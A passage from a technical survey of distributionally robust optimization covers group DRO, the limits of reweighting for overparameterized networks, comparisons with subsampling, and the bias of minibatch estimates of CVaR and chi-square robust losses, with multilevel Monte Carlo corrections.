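where $\mu_1$ is the starting multiplier and $B$ is the larger of $\rho$ and the highest value $D$ can take.

With a tiny $\mu_1$, the right-hand side of this bound is close to zero, but only because the adversary then ignores the constraint and easily exceeds the loss of $\psi^*$. A second bound limits how far $D$ exceeds $\rho$ on average. It also falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$, but its constant grows like $1/\mu_1$ as $\mu_1$ shrinks. A good starting multiplier has to balance the two bounds.

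The second inequality in the chain requires a perfect inner search. Wen and Yang use this in their proof but don't list it among the theorem's conditions. Zhang and colleagues state it openly and add that an imperfect search increases the bound by its average error. Sinha and colleagues could guarantee the inner search by keeping $\gamma$ above the curvature, but no comparable condition is available for a neural generator. Its objective is not concave, so a few gradient steps are not guaranteed to find the worst case. The $1/\sqrt K$ rate therefore describes only how the multiplier converges, not whether the generator has found the worst case. Zhang and colleagues' bound for the whole procedure, including the outer decision, also contains a term of order $\sqrt\rho$ that more iterations do not remove.

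Wen and Yang tested their method on forecasts of emissions from electricity generation. They trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 other combinations of region and year. Their method's mean squared error averaged 0.0163, compared with 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0288 for KL-based DRO and 0.0342 for a Wasserstein method. Ordinary training on data from a diffusion model, with no adversary, had an error of 0.0271. The extra data alone therefore accounts for more than half of the total improvement, and the adversary accounts for the rest.

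Zhang and colleagues tested their method on the newsvendor problem, which Scarf studied in 1958. On synthetic demand with rare surges, it cut the extra cost over a perfectly informed decision from 22.6 to 9.0 in the rare situations, while Wen and Yang's method cut it to 15.9. The gain was much smaller on real retail sales of 20 products, where Zhang and colleagues' method had an average cost of 1,203, compared with 1,230 for the non-robust decision and 1,213 for a Wasserstein adversary. Wen and Yang's method led to far too much stock being ordered and had an average cost of 1,712.

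The last test was a robot crossing the paths of pedestrians, whose movements a pretrained generator predicted. Over 200 tasks, the non-robust plan collided with a pedestrian (came within half a meter) 22 times, and the plan trained against the generative adversary did so 11 times. Training against a Wasserstein adversary that could change the predicted paths freely led to 34 collisions, and the robot reached its goal only 142 times, compared with 195 for the generative adversary. With KL reweighting of the predicted paths, the robot had 14 collisions and reached its goal every time. The difference of three collisions between KL reweighting and the generative adversary is small for 200 tasks built from 50 scenes, but KL reweighting also had more near misses, 90 compared with 55.

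## 2019: worst-group training of neural networks, and why it needs strong regularization

A generative model keeps the adversary realistic by limiting the data the adversary can produce. A simpler way is to let the adversary choose only the proportions of a few predefined groups. The argument for this restriction came from a negative result about adversaries that reweight individual examples.

### Why reweighting single examples can return the ordinary classifier

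Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2018, proved that f-divergence DRO can lead back to the ERM solution in classification. Their simplest theorem concerns the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. All wrong answers have the same loss, so the adversary gains equally from any of them, and the worst case depends only on the fraction $e$ of answers that are wrong. For a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, the variance formula gives a worst-case error of

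$$e+\sqrt{e(1-e)},$$

which reaches 1 at $e=0.5$. A classifier with 10% errors has a worst-case error of 40%, and one with 20% errors has a worst-case error of 60%. It makes no difference whether the errors are spread evenly or fall entirely on one minority. Until the worst case reaches 1, a lower average error always means a lower worst-case error, so both objectives prefer the same classifier.

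Hu and colleagues proved two theorems for training with a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as cross-entropy. With unlimited data and a model class that contains every possible function, f-divergence DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. For limited model classes, including neural networks with a single output, wherever the DRO gradient is zero, the ERM gradient for a steeper loss is also zero. This is because the adversary's weight on an example is a non-decreasing function of its loss, and multiplying the loss gradient by such a weight gives the gradient of a steeper loss. For chi-square, the steeper loss is proportional to the square of the original loss's excess over a threshold, the quantity that Hashimoto and colleagues minimized.

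The theorem about unlimited data assumes a model that can represent any function. A model with limited capacity does change when the loss gets steeper, and in the tests by Hashimoto and colleagues this change helped minority users. But a steeper loss also makes the model more sensitive to outliers, and it doesn't favor one group over another.

Hu and colleagues therefore had the user divide the data into groups, for example by class, and let the adversary change only the group proportions, within an f-divergence ball. They tested linear classifiers in 12 comparisons on eight datasets, measuring the error under the worst allowed mixture of groups. On the Adult census data, this error was 30.4% for both ERM and ungrouped KL DRO and 19.1% for grouped DRO, although grouped DRO's ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. Grouped DRO beat ERM in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other, while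 ungrouped DRO beat ERM in only two.

### The group objective and its algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues dropped the ball and allowed every mixture of the groups. The worst mixture is then a single group, so the objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{q}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, $m$ is the number of groups, and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one.

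The dual form is of little use here. The maximum over $m$ groups is a CVaR over groups at level $1/m$, so

$$\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\sum_{g=1}^m\big(L_g(\theta)-\eta\big)_+\Big\}.$$

Here the positive part applies to the average loss of a whole group, not to the loss of one example as in the CVaR of the earlier sections, and a batch can only estimate that average. Suppose a group has two examples with losses 1 and 3, and the threshold $\eta$ is 2.5. The group's average loss of 2 is below the threshold, so its term is zero. If training draws one example at a time, the term is either 0 or 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and half the draws push the model to improve a group that should contribute nothing. With one draw per group, the method in effect minimizes a CVaR over single examples instead of over groups.

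Sagawa and colleagues instead store the $m$ group weights and update them alongside the model. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a group $g$, with equal probability for every group, and then an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{s_q\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $s_q$ is the adversary's step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
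4. Move the model by $-s_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$, so that groups with larger weights get larger steps.

Steps 2 and 3 are the exponentiated gradient update from the 2016 work. Drawing groups uniformly avoids dividing by small probabilities, which caused the huge estimates in Namkoong and Duchi's method. Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary stochastic gradient descent for the same number of passes over the data.

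For convex losses, they prove that the average of the models visited in $T$ rounds has an expected worst-group loss within

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(R^2L^2+B^2\log m)}{T}}$$

of the best achievable. Here $R$ bounds the size of the parameters, $L$ bounds the gradient of the loss, and $B$ bounds the loss itself. The factor $m$ comes from the uniform draws. Each group comes up once in $m$ rounds on average, so an unbiased estimate of its loss has to multiply the observed loss by $m$. With all three constants equal to 1 and a million rounds, the bound is 0.04 for four groups but 0.92 for 64 groups. Since the losses lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 0.92 says almost nothing. (Methods from 2022 onward reduce this dependence on $m$.)

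An earlier group DRO algorithm, by Yonatan Oren and colleagues, trained at each step only on the group with the worst average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and it had no convergence guarantee. When two groups have nearly equal losses, noise in the estimates determines which one the algorithm trains on. Multiplicative weights change gradually. With four groups and $s_q=0.1$, a group whose loss stays 1 above another's takes about 92 rounds to reach ten times the other's weight. If the gap is only 0.02, it takes about 4,600 rounds, so a few misleading batches have little effect.

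### When the network fits all its training data

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds that they cut out and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA is the set of celebrity photographs described earlier, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the smallest group is blond men.
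- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nothing", and in the smallest group, with 1,521 pairs, a sentence with such a word does follow from the first.

They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the image sets, and BERT, a language model, on the sentences. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, in percent, on the training and test data.

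| Regularization | Dataset | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
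| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, both methods fit the training data almost perfectly. If every training loss is zero, the average and worst-group losses are also zero, so the network is optimal for both objectives and the adversary's reweighting has no effect. Test accuracy on blond men in CelebA is poor because the network has memorized the blond men in the training set and does not generalize to new ones.

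The same networks are optimal under both objectives, but many different networks fit the training data perfectly, and the path taken in training determines which one results. This may be why group DRO was 17 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds even under standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly under those settings, but that is true only of CelebA and MultiNLI.

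The remedy was to regularize the network so strongly that it could not fit every training example. An $\ell_2$ penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and to 1.0 on Waterbirds, and cut the learning rate to 0.00001 to keep training stable. With this penalty, ERM makes its errors in the smallest groups, where they hardly affect the average, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7% even on the training data. Group DRO's worst-group training accuracy was 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, so most of this advantage carried over to the test data.

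Early stopping had a similar effect. The image networks trained for a single pass over the data, which is about 37 updates on Waterbirds, and BERT trained for three passes. Group DRO's average accuracy was one to three points lower than ERM's. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped, but no $\ell_2$ penalty between 0.01 and 10 improved BERT's worst-group accuracy.

Group DRO tolerates some error in the groups. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a related one, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. The strongly regularized model still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the gender label and 37.8% for ERM.

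### Extra weight for small groups

Strong regularization does not make the generalization gap equal across groups. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's test accuracy was 15.4 points below its training accuracy, and the largest group's was only 1.0 point below. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\Big\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\},$$

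where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $C$ is a constant that the trainer tunes. Statistical bounds on generalization error often shrink like one over the square root of the sample size, which suggested this form.

The added term does not depend on $\theta$, so it has no gradient and affects training only by changing which group the adversary favors. With $C=2$, the best value on the Waterbirds validation data, the smallest group, waterbirds on land, gets an extra 0.27, and the largest, landbirds on land with 3,498 images, gets 0.03. Training therefore keeps emphasizing waterbirds on land until their loss is about 0.23 below that of landbirds on land. In ERM, the same terms would add up to a constant and have no effect on training.

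With a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. At $C=4$ on Waterbirds, the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups did better while the larger ones did worse.

### Can fixed weights replace the adversary?

A simpler way to protect small groups is *upweighting*, which draws every group with equal probability and then trains as usual. Sagawa and colleagues compared the three methods after a search over penalty strengths and stopping times. They let group DRO tune $C$ as well, but only at one penalty strength. The worst-group test accuracies were:

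| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Most of the gain on the image sets came from weighting the groups equally. On MultiNLI, this upweighting did worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

When the losses are convex and a saddle point exists, the robust model is among the minimizers of the loss with group weights fixed at the adversary's saddle-point values. But finding these weights requires solving the DRO problem, and equal weights may not match them.

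For non-convex losses, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, which a simplified version with three possible models makes easy to check:

| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

DRO chooses model C. With a weight of $w$ on point 1 and $1-w$ on point 2, the weighted losses are $1-w$ for A, $w$ for B and 0.6 for C. One of the first two is always 0.5 or less, so weighted training never chooses C. If the losses were convex, a model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point and beat C. Like the two-setting example in the first section, this problem has no saddle point.

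The counterexample proves that fixed weights can fail, but upweighting may have failed on MultiNLI only because equal weights were the wrong ones.

### Why the weights stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) turned the zero-loss argument into theorems in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They considered every algorithm that trains on a weighted average of the losses, with weights that may change at each step, including ERM, upweighting, group DRO and f-divergence DRO.

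Suppose a linear model has more parameters than training examples and is trained with the squared loss on linearly independent inputs (none is a combination of the others). The gradient of the loss on an example is a multiple of its input, so every update is a combination of the training inputs, however the examples are weighted. For example, let the inputs be $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, with targets 3 and 0, and let all parameters start at zero. The parameters then stay in the plane spanned by the two inputs, where only $(2,-1,1)$ fits both examples. Weighting the examples 0.9 and 0.1 changes the path and speed of training, but if the training loss reaches zero, the model still ends at $(2,-1,1)$.

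Zhai and colleagues also prove that the training loss reaches zero when the learning rate is small and each example's weight converges to a positive value. In an experiment with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, a linear model with 784 parameters converged to the same point under ERM, upweighting and group DRO.

Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models during training, and the difference between the predictions of the reweighted model and those of ERM shrinks to zero as the width grows. For cross-entropy and similar losses, the parameters grow without limit, but in a linear model their direction converges to the *max-margin classifier*, the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. This boundary does not depend on the example weights.

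A penalty changes the trained model only if it is strong. Zhai and colleagues penalized the squared distance of the parameters from their starting point. If a wide network's training loss still falls below $\epsilon$ under this penalty, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most order $\sqrt\epsilon$. In the six-digit experiment, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 left the three models identical, while a coefficient of 10 separated them but kept the training loss above zero. These results agree with Sagawa and colleagues' findings on CelebA.

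The theorems assume very wide or linear models and long training. The second assumption is hard to meet in classification. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, retrained the last layer of standard networks with cross-entropy and found that it had not reached the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The weights may therefore affect the trained model in any run of practical length, which would be consistent with the 17-point gap on Waterbirds.

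Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that DRO with early stopping beats ERM on some easy tasks, but they point out that two large benchmark studies of real distribution shifts found no significant gain over ERM even with early stopping. They see more promise in additional data, better pretrained models to start from, and losses that require larger margins for smaller groups.

### Throwing data away

A max-margin boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. Reweighting those examples does not move the boundary, but removing some of them usually does. *Subsampling* randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and about 3% of CelebA. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared subsampling with upweighting, ERM and group DRO.

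They gave each method 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Besides the three datasets above, they used CivilComments, a collection of online comments, where the task is to recognize toxic ones and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. These are the worst-group test accuracies:

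| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Upweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. On each of these datasets, the differences among the three methods that use group labels are not statistically significant. Subsampling was about seven times faster per pass over the data.

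Idrissi and colleagues got much higher worst-group accuracy from ERM than Sagawa and colleagues did in 2019. It rose from 63.7% to 85.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 79.7% on CelebA. Unlike Sagawa and colleagues, they also tuned the learning rate and batch size for the worst group. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. On MultiNLI it fell only from 11 points to 10, so the lead there does not depend on a weak baseline.

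Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because its shortcut is mild. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model can't rely on negation alone. Balancing the groups removes the shortcut but discards, or hardly uses, most of the data. Group DRO can put moderate weight on the small groups and still learn from the rest.

When they allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for upweighting, but only 1.5 for subsampling, which agrees with the theory of Zhai and colleagues. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for max-margin classifiers, deleting examples to balance the groups lowers worst-group error when the features have heavy tails. Roughly, a large group then contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these push the boundary toward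 the small group.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers compare their methods with group DRO without running it. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes all of its group DRO results from earlier papers, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* lists the 2019 figures, 91.4% for Waterbirds and 88.9% for CelebA. Because ERM's results changed between 2019 and 2021, a lead of a few points over such copied figures is weak evidence that a method is better.

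Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, did rerun several methods on identical features. They froze a ResNet-50 that they had trained with ERM and fitted only a new last layer. One of the methods was deep feature reweighting (DFR), which fits the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. The worst-group accuracies were:

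| Method for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.0 | 41.6 |
| Balanced subsampling | 63.2 | 75.3 |
| Group DRO | 65.4 | 75.7 |
| DFR | 81.2 | 85.1 |

Group DRO and subsampling again perform almost equally, and DFR does much better than both. All the figures are far below the published ones, partly because the features come from a deliberately simple training setup. These results therefore do not show what group DRO achieves when it trains the whole network.

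Hill and colleagues studied why retraining the last layer works. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, both in the data for the full network and in the held-out data for the last layer. Retraining helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. They explain this with an earlier finding that the best mixture for this dataset contains more examples from the majority groups. This would also explain why group DRO, which can settle on unequal weights, does better on MultiNLI than methods that force the groups to be balanced.

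Small datasets are harder for all these methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used image sets with very few minority examples in both the training and validation data, and applied group DRO to correct an already biased network. Methods that first analyze which image features the network uses generally did better than group DRO and DFR. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy became unreliable because the validation data had so few minority examples. The Waterbirds benchmark does not show this problem because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in its validation set. They acknowledged at the time that a skewed validation set would make tuning harder and noisier.

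Group DRO also assumes that each group has the same distribution in deployment as in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the existing methods it tested lost considerable worst-group accuracy. The paper's method also protects against changes within each group, as does *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), which puts a Wasserstein ball around each group's data. The ambiguity sets in these methods need radii, which Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) learn from validation data in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*.

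High worst-group accuracy does not guarantee trustworthy uncertainty estimates. Octadion and colleagues used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels and calibrates a threshold so that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, here 90%. In one setting, with a single threshold for all groups, an ERM model's sets contained the true label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. The choice of training method changed the worst group's rate by up to 36 percentage points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with a separate threshold for each group. For ERM, separate thresholds raised the worst group's rate on all four pretrained networks they tested, without retraining.

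## 2020: how small batches distort the robust loss, and how to bound the multiplier

Unlike group DRO, CVaR and the chi-square sets need one adversary weight per training example. The simplest way to avoid storing all these weights is to find the worst-case weights within each batch. The resulting gradient is biased, as the first section showed, but a small enough bias would be harmless. Levy and colleagues worked out how large the bias can be and tested how much it affects training.

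### Why a batch understates the worst case

For the earlier losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5, the true CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ is 3.5, the average of the worst two. In a batch of two, the worst half is one example, so the batch's CVaR is the larger of its two losses. Drawing with replacement gives 16 equally likely ordered pairs. The larger loss is 5 in seven of them, 2 in five, 1 in three and 0 in one, so the batch CVaR averages 3.0. A batch of one has nothing to reweight, so its robust loss is the ordinary loss, which averages to the ERM value of 2.0.

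| Batch size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average CVaR of the batch | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.33 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 3.50 |

The error comes from the threshold $\eta$ in the dual form, $\eta+2\,\mathbb{E}[(\ell-\eta)_+]$. On the whole dataset, $\eta=1$ is one of the best thresholds. If every batch used $\eta=1$, the average over batches would be exactly 3.5. But each batch finds its own best threshold. The batch (5, 5) has a value of 9 at $\eta=1$ and only 5 at its own best threshold, and the batch (0, 0) has 1 and 0. Writing $h(\eta)$ for the dual expression computed on a random batch,

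$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_\eta h(\eta)\Big]\;\le\;\min_\eta \mathbb{E}\big[h(\eta)\big].$$

Training on batches minimizes the left-hand side, while the robust loss is the right-hand side. The same inequality holds for every divergence set. If the set has a radius, the minimum is also taken over $\lambda$. The average loss computed on small batches is therefore less than or equal to the robust loss.

Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega (2018), in *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Distributionally Robust Learning*, had already analyzed this bias and reduced it by enlarging the batch. Their method draws without replacement, which helps when the batch is a large part of the data. For the four losses, pairs of different examples average 3.33 instead of 3.0. The method multiplies the batch size by a constant factor at every step until the batch is the whole dataset, then uses full passes. They show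 that this geometric growth is computationally efficient for strongly convex losses. But the bias disappears completely only when the batch is the full dataset, which requires the computation that small batches were supposed to avoid. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation for Distributionally Robust Learning* (2020) instead gives a small-sample gradient estimate that has no bias.

### How fast the errors shrink

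Levy and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and bounded both the bias of the robust loss and the variance of its gradient. Below, $n$ is the batch size, the losses lie between 0 and $B$, and each example's gradient has norm at most $G$. The entries omit constant factors.

| Objective | Bias of the loss | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ | $G^2/(\alpha n)$ |
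| Chi-square, fixed multiplier $\lambda$ | $B^2/(\lambda n)$ | $G^2(1+B/\lambda)/n$ |
| Chi-square, fixed radius $\rho$ | $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log n/n}$ | need not shrink with $n$ |

The CVaR bound shrinks slowly as the batch grows. With the proof's constant of 3, guaranteeing a bias of at most 1% of $B$ at $\alpha=0.1$ takes a batch of 900,000 examples. For some data, the bias does shrink only as the inverse square root of the batch size. Suppose a tenth of the examples have loss $B$ and the rest have loss 0, so CVaR at 0.1 is exactly $B$. A batch of 100 contains ten high losses on average. A batch with seven has a CVaR of $0.7B$, but one with thirteen still has a CVaR of only $B$. Because no batch can overestimate the CVaR to offset the underestimates, the average over batches is about 12% too low.

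This example is hard because the losses jump from 0 to $B$ exactly at the CVaR cutoff. The four losses also jump there, from 1 to 2, and increasing the batch from 16 to 64 only halves the bias, from 0.10 to 0.05. If the losses were spread evenly between 0 and 5, the bias would be $1.25/(n+1)$, and quadrupling the batch would cut it to about a quarter. Levy and colleagues prove a bound of order $1/n$ for any divergence set when the sorted losses have no large jumps. For CVaR, the losses only need to have no jump near the cutoff.

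The penalized chi-square objective has a bias of order $1/n$ without any such condition. When $\lambda\ge B$, the variance formula $\bar\ell+\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(2\lambda)$ is exact. The variance within a batch of $n$ random draws is on average smaller than the full variance by a fraction $1/n$, so the bias is $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/(2\lambda n)$. For the four losses at $\lambda=5$, the bias is $0.35/n$, or 0.035 for a batch of ten.

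### Why a fixed radius makes the gradient noisy

The variance bounds for CVaR and the chi-square penalty come from bounding how much the gradient moves when one example in a batch changes. If that example's loss goes up, its weight rises and so does the threshold $\eta$. Every other weight then falls or stays the same, and the total decrease equals the increase in the changed example's weight. One example usually has a small weight, so replacing it moves the gradient only a little.

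With a fixed radius, $\lambda$ changes along with $\eta$, so this argument fails. Consider a batch of nine examples at $\rho=1$, six with loss 0 and three with loss 0.001. The radius is just large enough for the adversary to put all its weight on the three, and it does so even though the losses are almost equal, because no other allowed weighting gives a higher loss. Now replace one of the zeros with a loss of 1. The new example gets a weight of about 5/9, and each of the other eight gets about 1/18. The total weight on the three examples with loss 0.001 falls from 1 to about 1/6, while the total on the five remaining zeros rises from 0 to about 5/18. If the gradients of these two groups point in opposite directions, a single new example can reverse the batch gradient.

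Levy and colleagues construct a distribution in which this happens at every batch size. About half the batches contain a rare high loss, and their gradients differ from those of the other batches by an amount that does not shrink as $n$ grows. A fixed $\lambda$ prevents this because a difference of 0.001 between losses stays negligible relative to $\lambda$. For a fixed radius, the variance of the robust *loss* does shrink like $1/n$, so the problem affects only the gradient. Levy and colleagues leave open whether adding a chi-square penalty to the constraint would fix the problem.

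### A large batch's bias from a few examples

The bias bounds suggest large batches, but a large batch at every step takes a lot of computation. *Multilevel Monte Carlo* gives the average gradient of a large batch while usually drawing only a small one. Levy and colleagues adapted a version that Blanchet and Glynn had proposed in 2015. It has a smallest batch size $n_0$ and a highest level $j_{\max}$, and each training step works as follows:

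1. Draw a random level $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The highest level takes all the remaining probability.
2. Draw $2^Jn_0$ training examples.
3. Compute the robust gradient on the first $n_0$ of them.
4. Compute the robust gradient on all of them, and subtract the average of the robust gradients on the two halves. This difference is the correction for level $J$.
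5. Divide the correction by the probability of drawing level $J$, and add it to the gradient from step 3.

On average, the correction at level $J$ is the gradient of a batch of size $2^Jn_0$ minus that of a batch half as large. Dividing by the probability of drawing level $J$ makes up for how rarely it is drawn, so on average the estimate contains every correction once. Adding all the corrections to the average gradient at batch size $n_0$ gives the average gradient at $n=2^{j_{\max}}n_0$, because the intermediate terms cancel.

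The same procedure works for the robust loss itself, so it is easy to check on the four losses. With $n_0=1$ and three levels, the starting value averages 2.00 and the corrections average 1.00, 0.20 and 0.13. These four averages sum to 3.33, the value for batches of eight. The procedure draws $n_0(1+\log_2(n/n_0))$ examples on average, which is only four here. With $n_0=10$ and ten levels, an average of 110 examples per step gives the same bias as a batch of 10,240.

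The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. Suppose the level is 1 and the two draws are 5 and then 0. The starting value is 5, the correction is $5-2.5=2.5$, and the estimate is $5+2.5/0.5=10$, twice the largest loss in the data. For CVaR and the chi-square penalty, the average squared correction shrinks like one over the batch size, but dividing by the level's probability increases its contribution to the noise by the same factor. Each level adds about the same amount of noise, so the total grows only with the number of levels. Halving the probability at each level is the only choice that keeps both the noise and the number of examples this low. Blanchet and Glynn had made high levels rarer, which suits smoother quantities whose corrections shrink faster.

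For a fixed chi-square radius, the reversals described above make the corrections as large at high levels as at low ones. The noise can then grow in proportion to $n/n_0$, which cancels the saving.

Later papers use the same estimator in other problems. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) applies it to a regularized form of adversarial training, where it has the same bias as the ordinary stochastic gradient but takes much less computation. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to counter a bias that shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, as the bias of CVaR does in the worst case.

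### Searching for the multiplier in intervals

To handle a fixed radius, Levy and colleagues go back to the identity $V(\rho)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\{P(\lambda)+\lambda\rho\}$. They minimize the right-hand side over the model and $\lambda$ together, using multilevel estimates for both gradients. As the 2016 work found, gradient descent on $\lambda$ is unstable near zero, so they restrict it to the range

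$$\frac{\epsilon}{2\rho}\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;\frac{B}{\rho},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error that the trainer will accept.

The upper limit, $B/\rho$, does not exclude the best multiplier. The adversary can raise the weighted loss by at most $B$, so its penalty is at most $B$ and its divergence is at most $B/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above $B/\rho$, the divergence is less than $\rho$, and lowering $\lambda$ reduces $P(\lambda)+\lambda\rho$. The lower limit, $\epsilon/(2\rho)$, may exclude the best multiplier, but this raises the value by at most $\epsilon/2$. The slope of $P(\lambda)+\lambda\rho$ is $\rho$ minus the adversary's divergence, so it is at most $\rho$, and moving from a smaller $\lambda$ up to the limit adds at most $\rho \cdot \epsilon/(2\rho) = \epsilon/2$.

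Running stochastic gradient descent over this whole range would need on the order of $1/\epsilon^5$ gradient computations. The slope estimates for $\lambda$ can be as large as $B/\lambda$, so their maximum size depends on the bottom of the range, while the distance $\lambda$ may have to move depends on the top, which is $2B/\epsilon$ times the bottom. Levy and colleagues instead split the range into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower end. The product of slope and distance is then at most about $2B$ in every interval.

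They train a separate model on each interval, estimate each model's robust objective on a fresh sample, and keep the best model. With losses up to 5, a radius of 0.4375 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the multiplier's range is 0.114 to 11.4, and seven intervals cover it. The best multiplier for the four losses, $\lambda=2$, is in the third interval from the top, which runs from 1.43 to 2.86.

Training on an interval takes on the order of $1/(\lambda\epsilon^2)$ gradient computations, so each interval takes about twice as many as the one above it. The lowest interval, where $\lambda$ is near $\epsilon/(2\rho)$, takes the most, and the total over all intervals is of the same order, $\rho/\epsilon^3$. Choosing the best of the trained models adds at most that order of computations.

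### What the guarantees require

The table compares the number of gradient computations needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best robust loss when the individual losses are convex. It omits constants and logarithms. ERM needs $1/\epsilon^2$.

| Method | CVaR at level $\alpha$ | Chi-square penalty $\lambda$ | Chi-square radius $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passes over the data | $N/\epsilon^2$ | $N/\epsilon^2$ | $N/\epsilon^2$ |
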